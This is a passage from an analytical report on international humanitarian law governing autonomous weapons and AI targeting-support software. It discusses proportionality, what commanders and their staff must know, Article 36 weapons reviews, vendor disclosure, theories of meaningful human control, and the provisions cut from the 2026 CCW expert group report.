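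A loitering munition that homes in on radar signals might search 400 square kilometres of farmland for six hours. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, generally defends autonomous weapons but accepts that missiles of this type may home in on civilian radar stations. The user therefore needs to know whether the area contains an airfield or weather station whose radar could trigger the munition. Military radars are often mobile, so the user also needs to know which farms and villages they could reach within six hours and who is likely to be there. The military advantage of a strike can also expire during the search. If the munition is clearing a path for bombers that will have flown home by the third hour, a strike in the fifth hour may achieve very little.

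In a city, a user of the same munition must know far more, even though its sensor and error rate are the same. A radar vehicle could park beside almost any building. To estimate the harm from every foreseeable strike, the user would have to know how many people are in each of those buildings at each hour, and which strikes could cut off a hospital's electricity or a district's water. Probably no staff could find all this out and keep it accurate for six hours. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that where civilians are concentrated and circumstances can change quickly, a user cannot foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone.

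The user could instead have an operator look at each radar through the munition's camera and approve the strike. The operator would need to know only about one street at one moment, as the bomber pilot does. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require such an alternative if it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. The speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon.

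### Limits in place of knowledge

A user who cannot learn enough about a large area can choose a smaller one. Boulanin and colleagues build their framework on this idea, sorting the available measures into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and interaction between people and the machine. Together, the measures must give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. The table applies their framework to the radar-hunting munition and includes a cap on the number of strikes, which the ICRC also recommends.

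| Measure | What the user no longer needs to know | What the user still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Strike only objects that are military by nature | How people will use each van or house during the search | Which civilian objects resemble the target |
| Restrict the area | What is outside the boundary | Whether the weapon will stay inside it |
| Restrict the duration | What will change after the cut-off | What could change before it |
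| Cap the number of strikes | Whether further strikes would still be worth their harm | What each permitted strike could hit |
| Keep civilians out of the area | How many residents are near each possible target | Whether everyone has left and nobody can return |
| Have an operator supervise, with a veto | Some details that only become visible just before a strike | Whether the operator can see the target and react in time |

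Limiting how long a munition can search can reduce its user's work more than one might expect. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour can reach a given radar within one hour from anywhere in a surrounding area of about 79 square kilometres, and within six hours from anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres. Few people will walk towards a radar for six hours, and many have cars, but the calculation shows why forecasts of who will be present get worse so quickly. The user has much less to predict if the munition searches for one hour and then disarms itself than if it searches for six.

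States have used such limits before. In 1907 they agreed that certain sea mines had to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts from its ban weapons that, among other conditions, contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object and able to destroy itself. These rules limit the harm a weapon can do when nobody knows exactly what it will encounter.

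Landmines show the danger of relying on control of the surroundings to protect civilians. Armies put up fences and signs around minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to reduce the risk to civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Fences fall down, and people who need firewood or grazing land walk past signs. The user of an autonomous weapon has an easier task if the weapon is active for only an hour, because an exclusion zone has to hold for only that long.

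Each measure can fail, so Boulanin and colleagues expect users to combine them. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer veto an attack, so a munition that depends on supervision also needs to disarm itself when it loses contact. A software boundary is little use if false satellite signals can lead the munition across it. An operator watching live video may notice children beside a radar, but a map display may show only a symbol for the radar. To rely on a limit, users must therefore know a few things about the system, though far fewer than they would need to know about what might happen in a city over six hours.

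### Do the limits have to be fixed?

The ICRC wants states to write such limits into a treaty, including a rule that confines autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Wood thinks existing law is sufficient. It regulates attacks, so an autonomous weapon with known flaws may be unlawful in one place and lawful in another. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks could still be the most discriminating weapon available for an important attack. On this view, a commander should ask whether the weapon is predictable enough for the particular mission.

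Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a few dozen more in the office building next door during working hours. He stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but probably also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the commander would have to use the drone if these were the only options. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons wherever civilians are present would leave the commander with only the bomb.

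This is a good argument against a flat ban in cities if the drone's victims count as incidental harm, which lawyers dispute. But the commander in the example is exceptionally well informed, knowing how many civilians are in the building, when the offices next door are full and which household objects confuse the drone. The drone also searches only one building, a very tight limit on area. Wood concedes that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area could put large areas at grave risk.

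The ICRC's case for fixed limits is strongest when commanders know much less than this. An officer with ten minutes can more easily check whether a weapon will stay inside an evacuated zone than judge whether it is "predictable enough" for a district nobody has surveyed. The ICRC also points out that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that a shared rule would give them more certainty. But a fixed rule will sometimes forbid the less harmful weapon.

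Wood is right that the current proportionality rule sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres for a weapon's use. But the rule requires an estimate of harm, which makes some limit necessary in nearly every case. The less users know about a place, the more tightly they must restrict the weapon before they can estimate what it will do there. If they can't make that estimate even under the tightest limits that would let the weapon serve its purpose, they have no basis for calling the attack proportionate.

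### When a target waits for approval

Decision-support systems avoid the main difficulty, because a person can consider a particular target before anybody strikes it. An officer who approves an attack on one house does not have to judge every house in the district, so the ICRC's standard of all possible strikes does not apply. The officer must still allow for change, because hours or days can pass between the software's nomination of a target and the strike.

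Sari finds that the duty to verify continues until the attack. The British military manual requires staff to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, staff must keep reassessing people and objects on current intelligence to fulfil the duty, even after putting them on an approved list. The Norwegian manual adds that attackers who lose sight of a person must identify that person again.

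Suppose that on Monday a program nominates a house as a command post, with a 90% chance of being right. Such command posts move at unpredictable times, on average once every two days. By Thursday, a post that was there on Monday has about a 22% chance of still being there, so the chance that the house is a command post is about 20%. If nobody has updated the record, the screen still shows 90%. The approving officer needs to know when the program made its assessment and how quickly that kind of target moves. The estimate of civilian harm also goes out of date, possibly at a different rate, since a family can return to a house within an hour of the soldiers leaving.

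Unlike the user of an unsupervised autonomous weapon, the officer can usually deal with this by ordering another look shortly before the strike. A recent drone picture of the house may be more useful than a long study of how command posts move. The officer loses this advantage by approving targets in bulk. A commander who authorises overnight strikes on everyone the software rates above 80 does not know who those people will be, where they will be or who will be with them. That commander is in much the same position as someone activating an autonomous weapon, and has the same reasons to restrict the area, the hours and the number of strikes.

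## Who in the chain of command must hold this knowledge?

No single officer is likely to know everything that bears on an attack with a targeting system. With the launcher software, the developer knows that nearly every launcher in the training images stood under netting, and the tester knows the error rate. An analyst who has studied the orchard district knows that farmers there put nets over their lorries. The commander knows why destroying a launcher tonight would matter. Commanders who had to learn all of this themselves could approve very few attacks. But if these people never compare what they know, nobody will connect the netting in the images with the netting on the lorries.

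IHL allows people in the chain of command to share the work. The ICRC insists that people judge whether an attack is lawful, but this does not require each of them to gather the facts personally. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Voss quotes, accepts that people who approve attacks rely on information from others and cannot have personal knowledge of every target, but they remain responsible. If they have even a slight doubt, they must ask for more information, and the evaluation of that information must include "a serious check of its accuracy".

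### Intelligence that commanders cannot reconstruct

Commanders already depend on analysis they could not repeat. A report that a vehicle in a wood is a mobile radar may combine an intercepted signal, a satellite image and an informant's account with an analyst's judgement of how they fit together. Voss argues that commanders can use such reports responsibly if they know what to ask about them and if the analysts have followed proper standards.

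Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 sets out those standards for US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain the uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. For the vehicle in the wood, they might report that the signal matches a known radar, that the image is too blurred to rule out a large civilian van, and that they are assuming the vehicle has not moved since Tuesday. A commander who cannot match a radar signal can still see from this report that a new image would be useful.

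The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Suppose two reports each give a 70% chance that a building is a command post, but the first is based on three different kinds of source and the second on a single poor photograph. Another look is more likely to change the second estimate, so a commander who receives the second report has more reason to order one. A software score expresses likelihood at best. The launcher software's scores stay high in the orchard district, although nobody has tested it there. An analyst passing on a flag from that district should therefore report a high score and low confidence.

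Verbal labels can mislead too. According to Voss, "likely" in an American intelligence report can mean a chance of only 55%, and operations and intelligence staff use different terms for certainty. An officer who takes "likely a command post" to mean a 90% chance has misunderstood an accurate report.

A statement of confidence is also only as reliable as the analysis behind it. On 29 August 2021, the officer who approved an American drone strike in Kabul heard that the strike team was "beyond reasonably certain" that a car matched the threat it was tracking. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed several factors, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what people already believe. The officer could tell from the phrase how sure the team was, but not whether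 anyone had looked for an innocent explanation of the car's movements.

In 2019, a ground commander at Baghuz, Syria, had three reasons to think no civilians were present: the allied Syrian Democratic Forces had given assurances, American special forces could see no civilians, and nobody could make any out on drone video. The strike killed between 4 and 64 civilians, depending on the source. A later Pentagon review concluded that the commander had relied on data that was not fully accurate, through no fault of his own. A report that nobody can see civilians is reassuring only if the observer or camera would have detected them, and the same applies to software that counts people from the air.

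Commanders also influence what their staff know. Voss notes that American forces collect intelligence according to commanders' priorities, which rarely include civilian objects. If a commander asks only where the enemy's launchers are, there may be no analyst who knows how local farmers cover their lorries.

### What a weapons legal review can settle

An army's lawyers should examine a weapon before the army fields it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty covers study, development, acquisition and adoption, so reviewers can influence the weapon's design as well as approve or reject the finished product. States that are not party to the Protocol can conduct such reviews under their own rules, as the United States does.

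Reviewers usually judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused. They could, for example, approve the launcher software for open country and ban it where farmers use shade nets. Reviewers have weeks to study test results that an officer approving a strike would not have time to read, so a good review gives commanders a short list of restrictions they can trust.

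Even the best legal review of a weapon cannot show that a particular attack is proportionate. Lawyers who approved a munition two years ago could not know that a bread queue would form beside a tank this morning, or that the attackers would need only one of the four roads into a city. According to the ICRC, states have separate obligations to determine whether a weapon can be used lawfully and to ensure that their forces do use it lawfully. If an officer answers a question about civilian harm by saying that the system passed its legal review, the answer shows only that some attacks with it would be lawful.

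Software also changes after the review. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2026) points out that Article 36 does not define "new", so it is hard to say when an AI system that developers keep revising needs another review. Some suppliers sell AI as a service and update it continuously, usually through a cloud platform. Representatives of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary inquiry that product timelines in the AI sector run to weeks or months.

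A full review of every update would probably become a formality, but if nobody reviews updates, the approval will soon describe a program that the army no longer uses. One workable rule would be to reopen the review whenever a change could alter a fact that the reviewers relied on. A new font on the map display would not require a review. Retraining the software on new images would require one, because it could change what triggers a flag, and lowering the score needed to put somebody on a target list would too. Moving the software from open country to the orchards should also count, even if the code stays the same.

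Lawyers have already faced part of this problem with cyber weapons, which also change after an army acquires them. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on that experience to suggest when AI tools that keep learning need a new review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* similarly advises that states may have to vary their usual approach.

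Many decision-support systems may never be reviewed. Blanchard and Bruun consider autonomous weapons clearly subject to Article 36, but find it less clear whether decision-support systems are, because these inform an attack without carrying it out. A state could argue that a program that ranks names is office software and not a weapon, means or method of warfare. The ICRC, however, considers decision-support systems means of warfare when they are part of a weapon platform, and methods of warfare when they influence how forces use weapons.

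The ICRC's reading fits the purpose of the rule better. A program that proposes a hundred houses a day may affect who dies far more than a new fuse for an artillery shell, which would certainly need a review. The weakness of this reading is that it could also cover weather forecasts and road maps, since they influence how forces use weapons. States could avoid that problem by reviewing any software whose errors could plausibly change what an army attacks or how many civilians it expects to harm. They can do this even if Article 36 does not require it. Without such a review, commanders have no list of restrictions from people who had time to study the system, so someone else on the staff has to find out its limits.

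### What vendors know

Much of the information that reviewers and staff need comes from the companies that develop the systems. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, stresses that companies make the design choices behind military AI long before anyone deploys it. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, list several of these choices that matter legally, including the training data, the testing, the level of autonomy and the score at which a system classifies something as a target.

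Vendors remain involved after delivery. SIPRI's backgrounder *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinements from their suppliers during use. Armed forces that lack the technical literacy to manage a system independently will depend on the supplier's advice while they are fighting. If the launcher software starts flagging twice as many vehicles the day after an update, the vendor's engineers may be the only people who can tell whether the update changed the threshold or the enemy moved more launchers into the area.

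Vendors have reasons to withhold some of what they know. Competitors could learn from a company's training data, and a record of failed tests makes a product harder to sell. Armed forces keep secrets from vendors as well. If an army classifies the places where it uses the launcher software, a developer who knows about the software's problem with netting cannot warn the army about the orchards there.

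A vendor may also not realise which facts matter to a lawyer. Bruun and Goussac found hardly any references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of several companies, including Anduril, Palantir, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. This is weak evidence, since a company can employ lawyers without advertising them, but it is a reason not to let vendors decide which facts are legally relevant. Bruun and Goussac suggest contracts that require vendors to disclose information relevant to IHL. Such contracts would work better if they required vendors to state what the training labels meant, where the tests took place, which faults the testers found, who can change the threshold, and how much notice the army will get of an update.

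Even after disclosure, the state still relies on the seller's account. SIPRI's procurement report therefore concludes that states need their own experts, or trusted outside evaluators, to test suppliers' claims. In November 2025 the British Ministry of Defence began piloting the AI Model Arena, which compares models against standard benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It can expose an exaggerated accuracy figure, but its testers could find the fault with the netting only if they also knew where the army intended to use the software.

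Buying and fielding systems quickly makes all this harder. The US Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract terms on independent testing and performance monitoring, but SIPRI found it unclear how such guidance would work on that schedule. In Ukraine, units can buy directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. Buying directly lets a unit get drones quickly and tell the maker what it needs, but the unit may have no testers of its own to check the maker's claims.

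UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) offers companies practical guidance, but it is voluntary. IHL applies mainly to states, so an army that cannot get the information it needs from a supplier must get it another way or restrict its use of the product.

### When it is reasonable to rely on others

An officer can reasonably rely on others for most of this knowledge if the parts that affect the attack reach the officer in time and in a usable form. The table lists what each person could contribute.

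| Person | What they are well placed to know | What the approving officer needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the training labels meant and what each update changed | Notice of known faults and of changes that matter |
| Tester | How often the system errs, and in which conditions | Error rates together with those conditions |
| Legal reviewer | Which uses would be unlawful or have not been examined | Restrictions in plain words |
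| Intelligence analyst | Who lives in the area, what resembles the target, how old the data are | A comparison of local and tested conditions, with a level of confidence |
| Legal adviser | How the law applies to this attack | Advice on which gaps in the evidence matter |
| Operator | How the system is behaving today | Prompt reports of odd results |

The system's limits must be described in a way that somebody with a few minutes to decide can use. It would have helped the officer in the orchard district to read "Flags most vehicles under netting, so do not rely on it where farmers use shade nets", but not to read "Performance may degrade under distributional shift" on page 400 of a manual.

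Somebody must also compare the place of attack with the places where the system was tested. This comparison is easy to overlook because testers know the system and analysts know the district, and each may assume that the other has made it. Blanchard and Bruun suggest building checks on the system's output into the targeting process and assigning people to weigh that output and communicate it properly. Naming one analyst who must confirm the match before each operation would be a simple way to do this. If the analyst reports that nobody has tested the system anywhere similar, the officer knows to look for other evidence.

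Operators must also be able to report doubts up the chain of command. A drone operator who checks three nets on the target list in one morning and finds apricots under all of them has learned something about the software that the developer, the tester and the reviewer missed. This helps only if the operator can report it to someone with the authority to suspend the software, and does not expect a reprimand for slowing down work on the list. An intelligence officer had late doubts about the target in Belgrade that turned out to be the Chinese Embassy, but they never reached anyone with the authority to stop the strike.

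### Can everyone know a part and nobody know enough?

Dividing the work among these people can leave nobody with enough information to judge proportionality, even when they all do their jobs. It can also create what Blanchard and Bruun describe as a "many hands problem", in which it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a system's behaviour because that behaviour results from many people's decisions at different stages.

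Suppose one analyst reports that a man is likely to be an enemy commander, another that a certain house is likely to be his, and a third that he is likely to be at home tonight. By "likely", each analyst means a 70% chance, assuming the earlier reports are right. All three reports are accurate, but the chance that a strike on the house tonight would hit an enemy commander is only about 34%. An officer who hears "likely" three times may well feel surer than after hearing it once. Someone has to multiply the probabilities, and that isn't part of any of the three analysts' jobs.

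Agreement between sources can mislead in a similar way. An analyst may report that an informant has confirmed the software's rating of a man, without knowing that the software based its rating on the same informant's earlier reports. The officer then counts one source as two. To catch this, somebody must be able to trace both the rating and the confirmation to their origins.

These are good reasons not to leave every piece of knowledge with its specialist, but they do not show that every approver must understand the whole system. Facts can come from many people, but the person who weighs the harm against the advantage needs both estimates together. That person must know how likely the target is to be what the staff think it is, how far the civilian harm could exceed the estimate, what the estimate leaves out, what is most likely to make the system wrong in this place, and who checked these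 things. All of this can fit on one page if somebody competent has combined the specialists' reports.

If one officer with the power to stop the attack has considered that page, other approvers can rely on that officer for most purposes. A logistics officer who releases the munitions does not need to repeat the assessment. A pilot who receives coordinates doesn't need to know the software's error rate, but must speak up if the supposed depot turns out to have a playground beside it. If nobody with the power to stop the attack receives the page, the approvals do not amount to a proportionality judgement, however many there are.

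The approver's rank can make this harder. Armed forces often send the attacks with the highest expected civilian harm to more senior officers, who usually have wider experience of war but less contact with the software. A captain who has used the system every day for six months may know that it miscounts people in courtyards, while the general who must approve the strike sees only the count. The army could let the captain refuse, or require the captain's warning to accompany the request. If the request went up without the warning, the most dangerous decisions would fall to the people least able to question the estimate.

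## What do theories of human control and state rules require users to understand?

A general who approves a strike without hearing the captain's warning about the courtyards makes the decision but has little control over the estimate behind it. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and diplomats have often called what is missing "meaningful human control". They mean that people must know enough about a use of force, and keep enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. They disagree about how much knowledge is enough and who must have it. States have argued over the same points at the United Nations, where in September 2026 they cut several phrases directly about what users must know.

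### Three accounts of meaningful control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate with a 2013 paper on British policy. The paper called for a person to start each attack with a positive action and for somebody to be accountable for the outcome. Its most specific requirement was that operators and planners know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area, and why the system had suggested a particular object as a target.

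The last item would rule out a munition that searches for targets on its own, because nobody can learn before activation why it will pick a particular lorry. *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (Article 36, 2016) lists broader requirements, some of which an army can meet in advance. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. People must also be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable.

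Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. In their view, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Developers must also design and test the weapon, and armed forces must train its operators, so that human control is effective. Horowitz and Scharre started from existing weapons because a standard that ordinary guided missiles could not meet would be little help in understanding autonomy.

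In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, adapting an older theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

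The launcher software fails the tracking condition in the orchard district because it responds to netting, whereas an attacker's reason for striking a vehicle is that it fires rockets. The tracking condition applies to the machine, not to the user's knowledge, but somebody has to know what the software responds to before anyone can tell whether it meets the condition.

It is harder to say whether anyone met the tracing condition. The developer and the analyst each knew one of the two facts about netting, but neither could foresee the effect of using the software among the orchards. Because they could have shared what they knew, a lenient reader might say that both were "in a position to understand". The information "available" to the reasonable commander is ambiguous in the same way, and the stricter reading is again more useful. It requires that somebody had a realistic opportunity to put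 the two facts together.

### What do these accounts add to the proportionality rule?

Horowitz and Scharre's information requirement adds little by itself, because it refers back to the law. If an attack may harm civilians, "sufficient information" must include whatever the proportionality rule requires. But their wording gives the weapon the same status as the target and the context, so an officer who has studied the target carefully but knows nothing about the munition does not meet the requirement.

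The other two accounts cover more than the proportionality rule. The rule matters only when an attack may harm civilians, so it doesn't cover a munition that seeks out soldiers in an empty desert, but Article 36's requirements do. Control also begins long before an attack, with the people who label the training images and set the thresholds, whereas lawyers assess proportionality for each attack separately.

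Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require users to understand their own role. For example, an officer taught that the software "handles collateral damage" could understand its error rates well and still not realise that the law expects a person to weigh the harm. Other writers reach a similar conclusion by modelling control on a commander's responsibility for subordinates.

Their tracing condition is too weak for judging proportionality, because the "at least one person" who understands the system may not be the officer who approves the strike. An engineer at the vendor's office might understand the system thoroughly and accept responsibility for it, while the officer understands neither the system nor its limits. This could be enough to ensure that somebody is to blame afterwards, which is the two philosophers' main concern. It would not be enough under Article 57 unless the engineer's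 knowledge reached the officer.

Meaningful control also does not make an attack lawful. A commander with perfect information and the ability to abort a strike can still order one that he or she knows will cause excessive harm. The theories describe what people need to make the proportionality judgement, while the proportionality rule governs the judgement itself.

### Is "meaningful" too vague to apply?

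Critics object that the word has no agreed threshold, so every state can define it to suit the weapons it already owns. Article 36 partly concedes the point. It called such terms an "overarching shorthand" and said that more specific rules on control of the context and understanding of the weapon were needed to give them substance, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a record of the UN talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

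Vagueness alone is a poor reason to reject a legal term. "Excessive" and "feasible" have no thresholds either, and armed forces apply both every day. But they draw on decades of manuals, training and legal argument to do so, and they have much less of this to help them apply "meaningful control".

The three accounts are clear about extreme cases. An officer who has no idea what else could trigger a munition, or where it was tested, fails all three. An officer who knows about the netting, has chosen an evacuated area without orchards and can recall the munition would probably pass. The accounts do not settle whether an officer passes if he knows about the netting but has only a two-year-old map of the orchards. The proportionality rule is more helpful in that case, because the officer can ask whether a map that old supports any usable estimate of harm.

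Specific duties therefore matter more than the headline phrase. Campaigners want users to have "functional understanding", which means knowing what triggers a system, how it fails and what effects follow, but not necessarily knowing its code. In a statement to the UN talks in March 2026, the coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) described this as a key component of meaningful human control. A user who had answers to the ICRC's questions about sensors, target profiles and errors would have roughly this understanding. The states' draft did not use the term "functional understanding", but it described much of what the term covers.

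### The draft of December 2025

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group works by consensus, so one state can block any sentence. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) page for the 2026 sessions lists drafts dated 18 December 2025, 5 June, 7 July and 3 September before the final report.

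The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for complying with the law, including the proportionality rule. States were also to make sure that the people responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

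Another provision said that states "should" ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The draft named two ways to do this, which were realistic testing, and guidance and training for operators and the chain of command. It did not directly say which people needed to understand the weapon. Operators and commanders presumably did, since they were to receive the training, but a state could also claim to have complied because its testers understood the weapon.

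A later section helped to fill this gap by calling for understandable interfaces between people and machines, and for training that would teach personnel what the autonomous functions could and could not do "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". Under that last phrase, if the army was about to send the launcher software to a fruit-growing district, training on it would have to mention orchards. The section also called on states to take measures against automation bias. Most of these were things that states "should" do, whereas the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects was not qualified in this way.

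By the summer of 2026 the draft was stricter in one respect. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that the July version required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate. None of these four words appears in the December text. The ICRC considered the requirement that targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable essential to meaningful human control. It regretted that the July version no longer restricted the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature.

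### What states cut in September

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Korean magazine Hankyoreh21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) compared it with the June draft and found that many of the safeguards were missing. The table compares the main provisions on knowledge and control with the December version.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 | Positions on the change |
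|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects | Use banned if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Ban cut | Israel wanted to keep only "limited", and the US called the ban redundant |
| Understanding | Capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | Use and effects "can be understood" | The Chair reworded it because understanding is hard to ensure |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Not included, but in the June and July 2026 drafts | All four cut | Russia, India and Israel questioned some of the terms |
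| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Israel and the UK supported the change, and Portugal and Pakistan preferred the original |
| Number of engagements | Listed among the limits | Cut | The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Cut | Reportedly cut by the US and Russia |

Several of these cuts came at the end of the talks. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to the Post, American and Russian diplomats made sweeping changes on the last day, in a closed meeting without civil society observers. They removed the requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified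 targets before a strike. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice the number of diplomats in most other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, relays the same investigation for the Korean broadcaster SBS and dates the revisions to the final 15 hours.

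These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but public statements are consistent with them. In mid-September, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced changes "at last minute", some of them fundamental.

### Must an attacker be able to anticipate a weapon's effects?

Of the provisions cut, the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate matters most for proportionality. Hankyoreh21 reports that the Israeli delegation opposed the ban, arguing that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm on the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's own effects a condition of lawful use. The delegation also argued that unexpected things happen in war all the time.

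Israel is right that the law does not require a perfect forecast, but Israel also accepts a duty to make a reasonable assessment. With an autonomous weapon, the expected harm depends largely on what the weapon does. The user of a munition that will search a district for six hours can estimate civilian deaths only by anticipating what it will strike and who will be nearby. A user who cannot anticipate this cannot make a reasonable assessment.

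Singapore had a similar worry but drew the opposite conclusion. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one of the debates, its delegate wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in another paragraph about effects, because the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested "reasonably anticipated". Such wording would have met most of Israel's objection and kept the requirement.

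The United States opposed the ban for a different reason. It said the provision duplicated another one, under which states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. This contradicts Israel's objection that the ban went beyond existing law. If the United States was right, existing law already forbids using a weapon with unforeseeable effects. Austria agreed with the United States about the law but wanted to keep the provision, and pointed out that it had been there for a long time without any delegation objecting.

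This disagreement limits what anyone can infer from the deletion. Removing a sentence as redundant, which is how the United States explained the deletion, does not reject the sentence's content. That is a good answer to any state that later argues the experts rejected a duty to anticipate effects. The report also cannot repeal Article 57, because it is not a treaty. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that the text neither creates nor alters obligations, and that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing IHL.

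### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

The Chair openly made and explained one of the smallest changes. According to the 3 September transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the new draft would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". When he presented the final report later that month, he said its risk-reduction measures were based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

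He had a point, since a state can send an officer on a course but cannot guarantee that the officer learns anything. But the December draft had already dealt with this by naming testing and training as the means, both of which a state can carry out. The new wording applies the requirement to the weapon instead of the people. The launcher software arguably meets the requirement, because a tester who edited the nets out of a thousand images could have understood the software, even though the officer who sent it to the orchards did not.

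Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar concession in their tracing condition, which also accepts someone who is in a position to understand. But they require a particular person to be in that position and to be answerable. Even if somebody could understand a weapon, its user may have no access to that person or to the test results.

The four adjectives in the summer drafts met more opposition. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that engineers in AI and robotics already use these terms. The representative defined traceability as recording, keeping and being able to reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Predictability was defined as reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability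 as understanding them in those conditions.

By these definitions, predictability contributes most to judging proportionality before an attack. Traceability helps investigators afterwards and can help correct the next estimate. Italy defended explainability by arguing that people who understand how a system reaches its results can find possible biases and address them.

Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for systems to be predictable. The July draft had required "adequately" predictable functions, a modest standard that the existing ship-defence guns would presumably meet. The final report contains none of the four words.

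Hankyoreh21 also reports the removal of a rule that would have stopped a weapon from materially changing its targets or mission without human approval. Türkiye was still explaining how it read a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, so if the magazine is right, this rule was one of the last to be removed. Its removal would matter to users because a commander who understood a munition at activation may not understand its mission two hours later if the munition can change that mission itself.

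### "Control and human judgment"

Delegates argued at length about the order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control". The drafts had required "human judgement and control", but the final report refers to "control and human judgment", in which "human" clearly applies only to judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group on the last day to attach "human" to both nouns. Portugal insisted that control must be human, and critics feared that the new order would let a state count a machine's own operation as control.

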